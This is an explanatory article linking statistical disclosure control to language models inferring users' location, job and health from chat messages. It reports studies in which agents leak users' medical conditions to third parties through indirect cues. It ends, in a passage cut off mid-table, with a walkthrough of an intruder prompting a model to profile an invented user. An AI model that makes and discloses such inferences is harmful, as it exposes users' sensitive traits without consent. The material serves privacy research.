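# Inferring sensitive personal attributes from conversation as a disclosure control problem

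## Disclosure control in official statistics, and conversation as data

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical offices use to publish data without revealing confidential facts about the people in them. It grew out of censuses and surveys, where a reader can sometimes work out one person's income or illness by combining a few harmless-looking figures. Conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a related problem. A model can often estimate where a person lives, their job or their illness from casual remarks that mention none of these, which researchers call attribute inference. In both settings, someone learns a fact that nobody meant to tell them. Statisticians have spent decades defining such disclosures, measuring their likelihood and looking for ways to prevent them.

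### Why statistical offices publish detail and keep confidences

*Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, by Lin and Slavković, describes a statistical office's dual mandate to protect the people who answer surveys and to release data informative enough for research and policy. These duties conflict. National unemployment figures are of little help in deciding where to open a job centre. Figures by district, age and trade help much more, but each added variable also narrows the group of people that a figure describes.

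The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, explains why offices must protect confidentiality. A 1992 United Nations principle requires them to keep individual data strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. The EU regulation on statistics adds a binding definition, which covers any data that allow someone to identify a person or business, directly or indirectly, by any means a third party might reasonably use. Offices also have a practical motive, since people give good answers only to an office they trust.

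*The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) divides the work into two stages, disclosure risk analysis and disclosure control. The office first estimates what an intruder could learn. An intruder is anyone who tries to learn a confidential fact about a person from data, and may be an ordinary user of the published file. If the risk is too high, the office reduces it by deleting values (suppression), replacing them with broader true ones (generalisation), changing them at random or swapping in false ones (perturbation), or limiting who may use the data. It then measures the risk again and repeats the cycle if too much remains.

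Utility, meaning how useful the data remain after protection, is the constraint. Without it the job would be trivial, because an office that publishes nothing discloses nothing. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, writes the problem as an optimisation. Let D be the survey data, f a protection method and f(D) the output that the office publishes. With R for disclosure risk, U for utility and ε for the greatest acceptable risk, the office looks for the f that

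maximises U(f(D)) subject to R(f(D)) < ε.

Skinner offers the formula mainly as a way to think about the problem. No single number can measure utility when many people use the same data for different purposes. Statistical offices also struggle to name an acceptable level of risk other than zero, which usually requires releasing no data. In practice, they can plot risk against utility for several candidate methods and compare them.

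### Identity disclosure and attribute disclosure

Identity disclosure, also called re-identification, means working out which person a record or text belongs to. Attribute disclosure means learning or closely estimating a confidential fact about a person, with or without naming them. An invented table shows why the two need separate names. A village clinic has 25 patients, treats each of them for one condition, and publishes these counts:

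| Age | Diabetes | Asthma | Depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 40–59 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 60 and over | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

The table contains no names, and nobody can tell the six patients aged 60 and over apart. But all six have diabetes, so a villager who knows that a 67-year-old neighbour attends the clinic can learn from the table that the neighbour has diabetes. From the bottom row alone, a guess of diabetes would have had only an 11 in 25 (44%) chance of being right.

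*Frequency tables*, the handbook's chapter on tables of counts, calls this group attribute disclosure and describes it as a neglected threat. It occurs when everyone in a group falls into one category or a few, and the intruder does not need to identify anyone's record. The intruder can also be someone in the data. For example, the one patient with depression in the youngest row can deduce that the other seven all have asthma.

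Merging the two older rows would leave 11 diabetics among 17 patients and cut the villager's certainty to 65%. But the table would no longer show that every patient over 60 has the same illness, which may be its most useful finding. Statisticians disagree about whether such an uncertain estimate counts as disclosure. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer include it, while *Measuring Risk*, an online guide to the field, treats inference from individual records separately.

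Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer sort the variables in a file into four kinds:

- Identifiers, such as a passport number or a full name, point to one person without ambiguity.
- Key variables, also called quasi-identifiers, are facts such as age, job or town that do not name a person alone but can do so in combination.
- Confidential variables hold the sensitive facts, such as salary, religion or diagnosis.
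- The remaining variables are neither sensitive nor much help in finding anyone.

A statistical office routinely deletes the identifiers. It can seldom delete the key variables, because analysts need them, but an intruder can match those variables against another list that includes names.

Statistical offices provide data in three forms. Tables give counts or sums for groups, as the clinic's does. Query answers are figures that a database computes on request, and someone can combine several of them to single out a person. For example, someone who asks the clinic how many patients have depression (five) and then how many patients aged 40 or over have it (four) can subtract to find that exactly one patient under 40 has it. Microdata are files with one record per person. They allow the richest analysis and carry the greatest disclosure risk, so offices often keep a detailed version for approved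 researchers and release a coarser one to the public.

All of these methods protect the confidentiality of data, but that does not amount to privacy. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer distinguish confidentiality, which concerns data, from privacy, which concerns people, so an organisation that has controlled disclosure should not assume that it has protected anyone's privacy. Lin and Slavković use the two words interchangeably for convenience, but still define privacy as a person's right to control access to information about themselves. A statistical office could violate that right by collecting answers it should not have collected, even if the table it publishes from them is safe.

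### Chatbots, histories, memory and agents

A language model learns from large amounts of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer messages. Companies build chatbots, also called assistants, on these models, and the company that runs a chatbot is its provider. A person's user history is all the messages they have sent to a chatbot. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Penny for Your Prompts* that a search is usually a few keywords, whereas chatbot users describe symptoms, legal troubles and money worries at length.

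Many assistants also keep a memory, a store of facts about the user that they reuse across conversations. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory from inference with the example of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. A memory stores things like her request. A model can also plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with the manager and the state of her health, none of which she has mentioned. Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks such as sending email or booking a hotel, often draw on memory.

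Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) link these systems directly to survey data in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They gave a language model the records of 240 people from a US national health survey, one at a time, and told it to play each person in a chat about feeling low, treating personal information as private by default. A second model answered without seeing the record. An inference model then read the transcript and tried to recover 21 attributes, including age, occupation and past counselling. Its first guesses were right for 33% of the attributes on average, or about seven per person. Allowing three guesses per attribute raised the share to 41%.

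The 41% figure is slightly inflated because one of the attributes has only three possible values. The simulated users also did not talk like real ones. The inference model found evidence of how depressed the speaker was in 86% of the synthetic chats but only 27% of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence of the speaker's sex in 25% of the synthetic chats and 86% of the real transcripts. In both sets, it found some evidence for about nine attributes per conversation, so the synthetic chats are more realistic in how many attributes they reveal than in which ones.

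### Three points at which conversation can disclose

Disclosure can happen as soon as the user's message reaches the provider, because the provider can run a model over the text. The holder of the data can therefore also be the intruder. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), many AI companies say they use conversations to train their models. Official statistics has no close equivalent to disclosure to the data holder. Hundepool and colleagues define disclosure as happening through released data, and Skinner excludes an agency's internal handling of answers from disclosure control. That makes sense for a survey, whose respondents know which facts they are giving. Alice meant to give the provider only a request for an email, but it could also learn about her health.

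Users do not always object to inferences about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, and the participants reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were generally comfortable with the provider making such inferences but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. The sample was small, and people willing to upload their chat histories may be less worried about privacy than most users, but their different attitudes to each recipient matter for the next point.

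A conversation or a stored history can reach someone other than the provider. Bekos and colleagues audited the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. The titles leak because tracking scripts routinely read the title of the page they run on. On a news site that title is a headline, but a chatbot writes one for each conversation that summarizes what the user asked. Among the general-purpose chatbots, 11 of the 13 that leaked conversation content also sent trackers the user's email address.

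Chat histories can also leak by accident. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed malicious access. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the leak also exposed business documents.

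An assistant's own reply can disclose a sensitive attribute when it goes to a third party. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent booking a hotel for a user with diabetes. The agent asks the travel coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the coordinator can guess the condition even though the agent never mentions it. To measure how often this happens, they planted records pointing to one sensitive attribute in an agent's memory, gave the agent a routine task that did not depend on that attribute, and had a separate model guess the attribute from the reply. They then took the rate of correct guesses and subtracted the rate for replies written without the planted records.

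Under instructions to protect privacy, three leading models named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guessing model still included it in its top three guesses in 16% to 25%. These rates count a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the condition away, so the risk from a single reply is lower. The definition of naming is also narrow. A reply that mentions carrying insulin counts only as an indirect cue, though the condition would be obvious to most recipients.

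### How a conversation differs from a survey file

A conversation has no fixed variables. A questionnaire determines the columns of a survey file, so the office can sort each column into one of the four kinds before release. In the chats of Wang and colleagues, the inference model found evidence for anywhere from one to 15 of 21 attributes, a list the researchers had to draw up themselves. One remark can also fall into more than one kind. "My dialysis unit has moved to the other side of the river" narrows down the speaker's town and reveals an illness. Lin and Slavković warn that surveys may come to pose similar problems, since a chatbot interviewer may draw out more sensitive detail than a fixed questionnaire would.

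Conversation data also have no fixed population. A statistical office knows whom its data cover, so it can count or estimate how many people share a combination of age, job and town. Sampling adds further protection. Skinner imagines a table in which 99 of 100 respondents in some group share an attribute. An intruder who knows a member of that group still cannot be 99% sure that this person has the attribute, because the person may never have answered the survey. A user history lacks this protection because it belongs to an account, and a tracker that receives the email address along with the conversation title can use the address to identify the user.

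Much of disclosure control hides a person among others, whether by merging small groups, as in the clinic's table, or by swapping values between records. Conversational text arrives from one person at a time, so there are no other records to merge or swap with, and anyone protecting a message has to decide what to change without seeing what other people wrote.

A conversation history also grows for months, with the assistant contributing to its growth, whereas a statistical office usually finishes collecting data before it assesses the risk. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from US Census microdata, over 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant could consult its memory of earlier sessions in one condition but not in the other, and the experimenters kept the same kind of record in both. By the later sessions,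 a model could infer more attributes from the records made with memory than from those made without it, and the gap generally widened over time.

The assistant's replies caused the increase in disclosure. Users' opening messages revealed attribute values equally often with and without memory. After the assistant had answered, 18.5% of user messages explicitly stated or confirmed a value with memory, compared with 12.1% without. For example, when the assistant has stored a mention of shift work, its replies in a later session treat it as known, and the user agrees and adds a detail, which is also stored. These users were simulated, but in a small pilot, all eight human participants also disclosed more with memory on.

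Finally, the recipient needs the detail to help. Hundepool and colleagues distinguish statistical use of data, which describes groups, from administrative use, which leads to a decision about a particular person. The principles they set out for releasing microdata permit only statistical use. An assistant's use always concerns a particular person. Analysts can tolerate a file in which some ages are false if the averages are still accurate, but a user asking about a drug dose needs an answer for their own age. When Kaneko and colleagues blocked every user message that stated or hinted at one of the 24 attributes, a model could infer less from the record, but the quality of the assistant's replies fell to roughly that of an assistant with no memory.

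## When an inference counts as a disclosure, and how the risk is measured

Blocking every remark that hints at an attribute makes an assistant much less useful, so anyone protecting conversations has to decide which inferences to prevent. Statisticians have argued over a similar decision since 1977, when Tore Dalenius defined a disclosure as occurring when publishing a statistic lets someone determine the value of a person's attribute more accurately than they could have without it. *RAPID* (Templ, Thees and Müller, 2026), a paper on measuring attribute disclosure, starts from that definition.

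This definition covers uncertain inferences. The village clinic's merged table would still count as disclosive because it lets the villager guess diabetes with 65% confidence, compared with 44% from the totals alone. The definition also covers people who are not in the data. Templ and colleagues point out that a published link between lifestyle and disease lets an intruder estimate the risk of someone who never took part in the study and who may not know of that risk.

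### Why no useful statistic can meet Dalenius's standard

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, turn the definition into a goal: nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. They prove that no useful database can guarantee this. In their example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women by nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but anyone who knows it can use the published average to work out Gross's exact height, even if her height was never in the database.

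The general proof follows the same pattern, using a technique from cryptography. Readers of a useful database must learn something they could not have predicted, and those unpredictable answers can serve as a key. If an intruder holds a person's secret encrypted with that key, the intruder can read it only by using the database. Publishing less precise answers does not prevent this, because the proof also works when the answers are only approximately correct.

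Dwork and Naor admit that such an intruder is arguably contrived. Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but does not show that ordinary tables reveal much. The more practical objection is that Dalenius's definition also counts findings that people want statistics to produce as disclosures. The standard example is smoking.

### Learning from the population and learning from a person's record

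In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) imagine a 40-year-old, Mr S, who we know smokes. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so we conclude that he has a raised risk of it. Researchers established the link before he was born, so it cannot have come from his records. By Dalenius's definition, the studies still disclosed something about him and every other smoker. Bun and colleagues reply that accepting this means defining science as an attack on privacy.

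*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) contrasts two inferences. One is that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer. The other is that a particular person has lung cancer because that person's own survey record contains the diagnosis. Only the second breaks confidentiality. A statistical office that limited how much any publication could change a reader's beliefs would also have to suppress the finding about smoking.

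The argument arose from a dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a guarantee that an output would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were used. Kenny and colleagues tested the protected data by using it to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate as those made with the 2010 census data, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, because the method relies on a statistical link between names, places and ethnicity, and the census exists to reveal such links.

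*The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) defends the other side. Accurate statistical prediction raises the risk to the individual, it argues, and the Bureau adopted the new system largely to stop people from inferring individuals' private racial information. Nobody in this dispute contests the accuracy figures. The disagreement is about what to compare them with, and Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, set out the options:

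- Absolute risk is the probability that an intruder can assign to a person's true value once the data are out. It involves no comparison.
- A prior-to-posterior measure compares that probability with the one the intruder held before the release.
- A counterfactual measure compares it with the probability the intruder would have reached if the office had left out this person's record and used everyone else's.

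In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was in the census category "White Alone", so anyone who knows this figure can guess a random resident's race with 89% accuracy. Publishing the figure therefore appears to put most residents at risk under the absolute measure, but it discloses practically nothing under the counterfactual measure, because removing any one resident leaves the figure at 89%. The absolute measure is also misleading when the intruder is a neighbour who already knows someone's race and marital status. Even a very inaccurate count of the national population would then be rated high-risk, although the neighbour learned nothing from it.

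Critics of the Bureau defended absolute risk by comparing it to a patient's chance of dying within some number of months, which the patient would surely want to know. Jarmin and colleagues agree that this chance matters, but reply that a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the treatment would change it. Their Montana example is persuasive, even though most of them work at the Bureau and are defending its choice of method.

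In a later article, *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues at the Bureau (2025) propose a similar rule. Under it, an agency should count an inference as disclosure only if it draws on information leaking from the person's own record. They note that 90% of Maine's population was non-Hispanic white in 2020, so a guess that a random resident is non-Hispanic white would be 90% accurate. They would not count this guess as disclosure, because it does not depend on that resident's answers.

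Hawes and colleagues ask how certain an inference must be to count as a disclosure. They consider levels from 99.99999% through 99% and 95% down to a coin toss, and conclude that there is typically no objective place to set the threshold. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer count uncertain estimates as disclosure and call the distinction between certain and probable disclosure false, because every such inference is subject to error. Their view is compatible with the rule that Hawes and colleagues propose, which concerns where the information came from, not how certain it is.

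In practice, statisticians have kept Dalenius's comparison and added a tolerance. According to *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024), Duncan and Lambert allowed an intruder to learn a small amount, limiting either the change in the intruder's probability or the final probability. In 1992, Skinner limited the final probability and called exceeding that limit predictive disclosure.

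It can be hard to tell whether an inference is about a population or a person. Jarmin and colleagues count it as a breach if data reveal that all ten people of one age, sex and ethnicity in a postal area have cancer. Yet if one of the ten had stayed out of the data, the other nine would still support the same conclusion about the tenth. They say the inference is probably not general, because it rests on only ten people, but they don't say how large a group must be to count as a population.

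Data about relatives make it even harder to separate disclosure about a person from knowledge of the population. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) studies what a reader can infer about someone from the data of people who resemble them. When people's data are independent, limiting the influence of one person's record limits inference about that person to the same degree. But heredity, contagion and friendship make people's data correlated, and an intruder may then learn much more under the same limit. A sister's genetic test is not part of her brother's record, but it can reveal things about him that few people would call mere knowledge of the population.

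### Who supplies the evidence in a conversation

The inference about Mr S depends on the general rule that smoking causes cancer and the fact that Mr S smokes. The rule comes from medical research. Bun and colleagues do not say who supplied the fact, and for their purpose they don't need to, because a statistical office is not responsible for what an intruder already knows. In a conversation, the language model has learned the rule from many people's writing, and the user supplies the fact in their own message.

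The defence that an inference is "only statistics" is a good reason to let a model learn that a certain drug treats a certain illness, but it does not justify whatever a provider or a tracking company does with a message that mentions the drug.

The result of the counterfactual test depends on what one removes. If a provider deletes one user's old chats from the training data, the inference barely changes, because the model still learns to associate the drug with the illness from thousands of other texts. If the model stays the same but the user never sends the message, the inference disappears. A provider can therefore truthfully say that training leaked nothing about a user, even while its model infers that user's illness from today's chat. By the standard of Hawes and colleagues, this inference counts as a disclosure because it draws on the person's own record.

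In one respect, the distinction is easier to apply to conversations than to a census. Jarmin and colleagues explain that a prior-to-posterior measure can filter out population knowledge if the intruder is assumed to know the population already and to learn nothing more about it from the release. A statistical office has to imagine this intruder, but a trained language model comes close to being one because its general knowledge stays fixed while it reads a message. Any change in its estimate of a user's attribute must therefore come from the message, so comparing the estimates before and after reading gives the same result as comparing against a case in which the user never wrote.

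But what the rule protects carries over less well to conversation. The American laws that Hawes and colleagues interpret protect the answers people give. When someone answers a survey question about diabetes, the fact is recorded, and disclosure means that the recorded fact gets out. A chatbot user who asks about keeping medicine cold has recorded only a question. An intruder could infer the illness without revealing any of the user's words, so a law that protected only the words would not count the inference as a disclosure. For conversation, the definition has to protect the attribute itself, even when it appears nowhere in the data.

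The source of the information shows that there is something to protect, but whether the recipient should be making the inference also depends on the recipient's role. A doctor who works out an illness from a patient's remarks is drawing on the patient's own words, just as an advertiser would be, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

### Two cues and one condition

Bayes' rule shows how the two ingredients combine. It takes the odds that someone has a condition and multiplies them by how many times likelier a cue is among people who have it than among people who do not:

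new odds = old odds × (probability of the cue with the condition ÷ probability of the cue without it).

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, and 1% of them have diabetes that requires insulin. At some point, 60% of these users and 2% of the others ask how to keep medicine cold on a flight, so users with the condition are 30 times as likely to give this first cue. A second cue, a question about the carbohydrates in a restaurant meal, comes from 50% of users with the condition and 5% of the others, so users with the condition are 10 times as likely to give it. All these figures are invented.

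The odds begin at 1 to 99. The first cue changes them to 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. The second changes them to 300 to 99, or 75%. Counting users gives the same result:

| Users | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Who show the first cue | 600 | 1,980 | 23% |
| Who show both cues | 300 | 99 | 75% |

A reader who sees the question about medicine but does not know who tends to ask it stays at 1%. A model that knows who tends to ask it can supply the factor of 30, but it also stays at 1% until the user's message gives it a reason to apply that factor. Nobody can therefore divide the gain of 22 percentage points into a part that came from statistics and a part that came from the user.

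Which of the two messages disclosed more depends on the measure. The first multiplied the probability by 23 and the second by about three, but the first added 22 percentage points and the second added 52. Jarmin and colleagues mention a related difficulty with ratios, which is that a tenfold rise in an intruder's confidence may be acceptable if it starts at one in ten thousand but not if it starts higher.

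A limit on the final probability can miss what several messages reveal together. If a filter stops any message from which a reader could infer the condition with more than 50% confidence, both of these messages pass, because the second by itself would raise the probability only to 9%. But someone who reads both reaches 75%. A statistical office faces the same problem when it publishes two tables from one survey, and Jarmin and colleagues require that a good risk measure allow risk to be added up across releases. In a conversation, that means measuring the risk from the message history as a whole.

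The 75% also depends on the cues being independent, meaning that even among people who have shown the first cue, the second is 10 times as likely with the condition as without it. Real cues overlap. For example, the parent of a diabetic child may ask both questions without being diabetic. If overlap made the second cue only twice as likely with the condition as without it among people who had shown the first, the probability would rise from 23% to 38% instead of 75%. An intruder who treats overlapping cues as independent will be overconfident.

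### Correct attribution probability and its baselines

Statistical offices need a figure for a whole file, and a common one is the correct attribution probability, or CAP. Researchers developed it for synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble a real file. Hu and Bowen (2023), in *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, describe the calculation. Take a real person j with key variables K and a sensitive value T. Find all released records with the same key variables, and work out what share of them also have the person's true sensitive value:

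CAP of person j = (released records that match j on both K and T) ÷ (released records that match j on K).

The CAP of the file is the average over everyone. The village clinic's table can serve as an example of a released file, with age group as the only key variable. For a diabetic patient aged 67, all six matching records show diabetes, so the CAP is 1. For an asthmatic patient aged 45, two of the 11 matching records show asthma, so the CAP is 0.18. The average over all 25 patients is 0.654.

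That number means little without a baseline, which is how well an intruder could guess without the person's own data. *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data* (2022) uses an intruder who draws a guess at random from the overall distribution of the sensitive variable. In the clinic, such an intruder would say diabetes 11 times out of 25 and would be right with an average probability of 0.363. The gain then becomes a share of the possible improvement, with 0 for no better than the baseline and 1 for perfect knowledge:

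(0.654 − 0.363) ÷ (1 − 0.363) = 0.46.

Knowing a patient's age group thus takes the villager a little under halfway from ignorance to certainty. The result is negative if a file leads an intruder to do worse than guessing.

The result depends on the baseline. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes reporting the CAP of the synthetic file next to two reference values. The first comes from always guessing the most common value, which in the clinic succeeds 44% of the time and reduces the share of possible improvement to 0.38. The second is the CAP of the original data. Comparing the synthetic file with the original shows how much protection the synthetic records add, but not how much an intruder learns. If the original data were highly disclosive, a synthetic file could have a lower CAP and still reveal a lot.

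CAP is undefined when no released record matches a person's key variables, because the formula then divides zero by zero. One of the versions in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (2024) treats these cases as zero, which lowers the average substantially when there are many of them. If 40 people out of 100 have a match and their CAPs add up to 30, the average is 0.75 among those 40 and 0.30 among all 100. In a survey file with age groups and districts, most people have matches. The problem is more serious for text because two users almost never write the same message, so nearly every CAP would be undefined if messages replaced the key variables.

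Hu and Bowen warn that CAP may understate the risk even where matches exist, since a real intruder could predict more accurately than by counting identical records. A machine-learning model can also learn from people who are similar but not identical. Language models do this with text, so measuring the risk in conversation requires scoring predictions instead of matches.

### Why accuracy misleads when one value is common

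Counting correct predictions is the simplest way to score them, but it fails badly for rare attributes. Three possible intruders making predictions about the 100,000 invented chatbot users illustrate this. One predicts that nobody has the condition, another that everyone who shows the first cue has it, and a third that only people who show both cues have it.

| Rule for guessing | People labelled as having it | Correctly labelled | Accuracy over all users |
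|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| The first cue means yes | 2,580 | 600 | 97.6% |
| Both cues mean yes | 399 | 300 | 99.2% |

The first intruder, who has read nothing, is right about 99% of users. The second finds 600 people with the condition but is less accurate overall, because they also assign 1,980 false labels. The third has a correct and fairly confident guess about the health of 300 people, but is only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the first.

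In real data too, a high average correct attribution probability (CAP) can hide low values for the people who have the sensitive attribute. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) measured CAP for marijuana use in a survey of young people in the United States. The average was 0.753 in the confidential file and 0.749 in the synthetic one, but most of those who used marijuana had a low CAP in both files. The high averages came mainly from non-users, whom an intruder could guess correctly because they did not use it.

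Studies of conversation also need a baseline. The inference model of Wang and colleagues guessed 33% of attributes correctly on its first try, but some of those guesses would have been right without any chat because some values are common. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the rate at which guesses are correct when the replies are written without the planted records.

### RAPID and disclosure as prediction

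Templ and colleagues designed their measure to deal with both problems. RAPID stands for Risk of Attribute Prediction-Induced Disclosure, and it simulates an intruder with a machine-learning model:

1. The intruder trains a model on the released data to predict the sensitive attribute from the key variables.
2. The intruder applies the model to real people whose key variables are known.
3. For each person i, the evaluator notes the probability g that the model gave to the true value, and the baseline b, which is the share of people in the original data who have that value.
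4. The evaluator calculates the share of possible improvement, r = (g − b) ÷ (1 − b).
5. The person counts as at risk if r is above a chosen threshold, by default 0.3. RAPID is the share of people at risk.

In the paper's example, 60% of the population is healthy, and the model makes predictions for three healthy people. It gives the true value a probability of 0.70 for the first, 0.85 for the second and 0.55 for the third. Their scores are 0.25, 0.625 and −0.125, so only the second person is at risk, and RAPID is one in three. For a number such as income, the measure instead counts how many predictions fall within a set margin of the true value, 10% by default. A prediction of 47,000 for someone who earns 50,000 is 6% off, so it counts as a disclosure.

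Templ and colleagues generated five synthetic versions of a US census file covering 32,561 people, trained a model on each, and used the models to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 72% of people were at risk at the default threshold, but fewer than 5% were at a threshold of 0.9. The researchers describe the thresholds as arbitrary and recommend plotting the share at risk across all thresholds, which seems wise given how much the result depends on the threshold chosen.

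The dispute about smoking also applies to the 72%, because education, occupation and working hours predict income well, and any synthetic file good enough for research will preserve that relationship. RAPID's baseline leaves out the key variables, so everything they predict counts as risk. Hawes and colleagues would exclude most of it as knowledge about society. *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data* (2023) raises the same question of whether a synthetic file that predicts cancer well from smoking habits is disclosive or simply good. The answer depends on whether the baseline leaves out the key variables, which follows Dalenius, or already includes what they predict, which follows Hawes and colleagues.

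Some of the risk that RAPID measures may be noise. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial people, Templ and colleagues varied the strength of the relationships in the data, and RAPID rose from 0.25 to 0.97 as these became stronger. At the lowest setting, they had reduced the relationships to noise, yet RAPID still flagged a quarter of the people. A model's probabilities scatter around the baseline, and some presumably cross the threshold by chance. To detect this, Templ and colleagues suggest repeatedly shuffling the sensitive values among the records, recalculating RAPID each time, and checking whether the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

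Most of the measure carries over to conversation. The intruder does not need to train a model, because a language model already contains the general knowledge, and the cues in a user's messages replace the key variables. The baseline becomes the share of users who have the attribute, or a better estimate if the intruder already knows something such as the user's age. A chatbot asked to guess an attribute usually gives a ranked list, so an evaluator who wants g has to obtain a probability from the model and check that it is realistic. For example, guesses made with 75% confidence should be right about three times in four.

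Rare conditions are a bigger problem for Templ and colleagues' score. In the example of the invented chatbot users, the score seems to depend on how common each value is, although they present it as unaffected. With a baseline of 1%, a user who has the condition is at risk once the model's confidence in it passes 31%, whereas a user who does not have it, with a baseline of 99%, is at risk only once the model's confidence in their health passes 99.3%.

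A model that treats missing cues as evidence gives users who show neither cue a 99.8% chance of not having the condition, which puts 92,169 healthy people over the threshold. Adding the 300 people with the condition who show both cues gives a RAPID of 92%. Nearly all the people counted are healthy, and their estimated chance of being healthy rose only slightly. Among the 1,000 people who have the condition, the figure is 30%. Templ and colleagues break down their income results by true value, and for a rare and sensitive attribute that breakdown is the result to report.

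### Confident guesses that are wrong

The intruder who looks for both cues also wrongly labels 99 people as diabetic. Some might be parents who carry insulin for a child. The model gives each of the 99 a 75% probability of being diabetic, and anyone who acts on that guess will treat them the same as the 300 who have diabetes.

These 99 people count as safe under both measures. The model gives their true value, "no condition", a probability of 25%, against a baseline of 99%, so the RAPID score is about −74, far below any threshold. The low probability for the true value also lowers the CAP average. A protection method that made an intruder confidently wrong about more people would improve both results.

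This makes sense for a statistical office, whose duty is to keep people's answers confidential, because a wrong guess suggests that it has done so. *Estimating the re-identification risk per record in microdata* recounts Lambert's 1993 distinction between perceived identification, in which an intruder is confident of having found someone's record, and true identification. The same distinction applies to attributes, since an intruder can be just as convinced of a false diagnosis as of a true one.

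Skinner (2012), in *Statistical disclosure risk*, separates the potential for disclosure from the harm it causes and argues that statistical science is better suited to assessing the potential. This division makes sense as long as harm follows from correct disclosure, but false attribution causes harm where the measured potential is zero or negative. Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy, cited by Templ and colleagues, fits these cases better because it does not require the prediction to be correct. Estimating sensitive information about someone against their will violates their predictive privacy if the prediction leads to different treatment that affects their wellbeing or freedom.

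A wrong guess can also force a true disclosure. If an insurer mistakes a parent for a diabetic, the parent can correct the mistake only by explaining that the insulin is for their child, which reveals the child's illness. Someone who never learns of the guess cannot correct it. A guess drawn from a published table exists only in the reader's mind, but an assistant with a memory may store its guess and use it again in later conversations.

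Evaluators can include these people by counting every label that a recipient would be confident enough to act on. An employer who has seen both messages and rejects anyone more likely than not to have the condition would reject 399 people, including 99 who do not have it. An insurer who has seen only the question about medicine and raises prices for anyone at least 20% likely to have the condition would charge 2,580 people more, including 1,980 who do not have it.

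## How language models infer attributes from dialogue

Anyone who can paste a message into a chatbot can make inferences like those in the diabetes example, because the model supplies the knowledge of what each cue suggests.

### From one message to a profile

An invented user asks a chatbot for help with a text to a manager:

"Can you make this sound less grumpy? I'm on nights on the ward all week, my P1 is off for the September weekend and my mum can't take him, so I need to swap Friday. And I can't move my bloods again, the clinic wants them every month."

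To turn this into a profile, an intruder adds an instruction to infer the writer's home, job and health, with reasons and up to three guesses for each. The model has to pick out the telling details and connect them to facts about the world:

| Cue | Knowledge that gives it meaning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "my P1" | Schools in Scotland and Northern Ireland call the first year of primary school P1 | A child of about five, and a home in one of those places |
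| "the September weekend" | This is a local holiday in Glasgow and some other parts of Scotland | A home in or near Glasgow |
| "on nights on the ward" | Hospital wards need staff overnight | A nurse, healthcare assistant or doctor |
| "my bloods", every month | "Bloods" is British for blood tests, and some drugs for arthritis and bowel disease require regular ones | A long-term illness |

The message names neither a town nor an illness. Each cue to where the writer lives is weak on its own, so the model has to combine them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 parents in the United Kingdom use the chatbot. Half of those in Scotland and Northern Ireland would write "P1" in a message like this, but only 0.5% of those in England and Wales. Twenty percent of parents around Glasgow would mention the September weekend, compared with 4% in the rest of Scotland and 0.5% elsewhere.

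| Home | Parents | Who write "P1" | Who write both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow area | 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Rest of Scotland | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Northern Ireland | 3,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| England and Wales | 89,000 | 445 | 2 |
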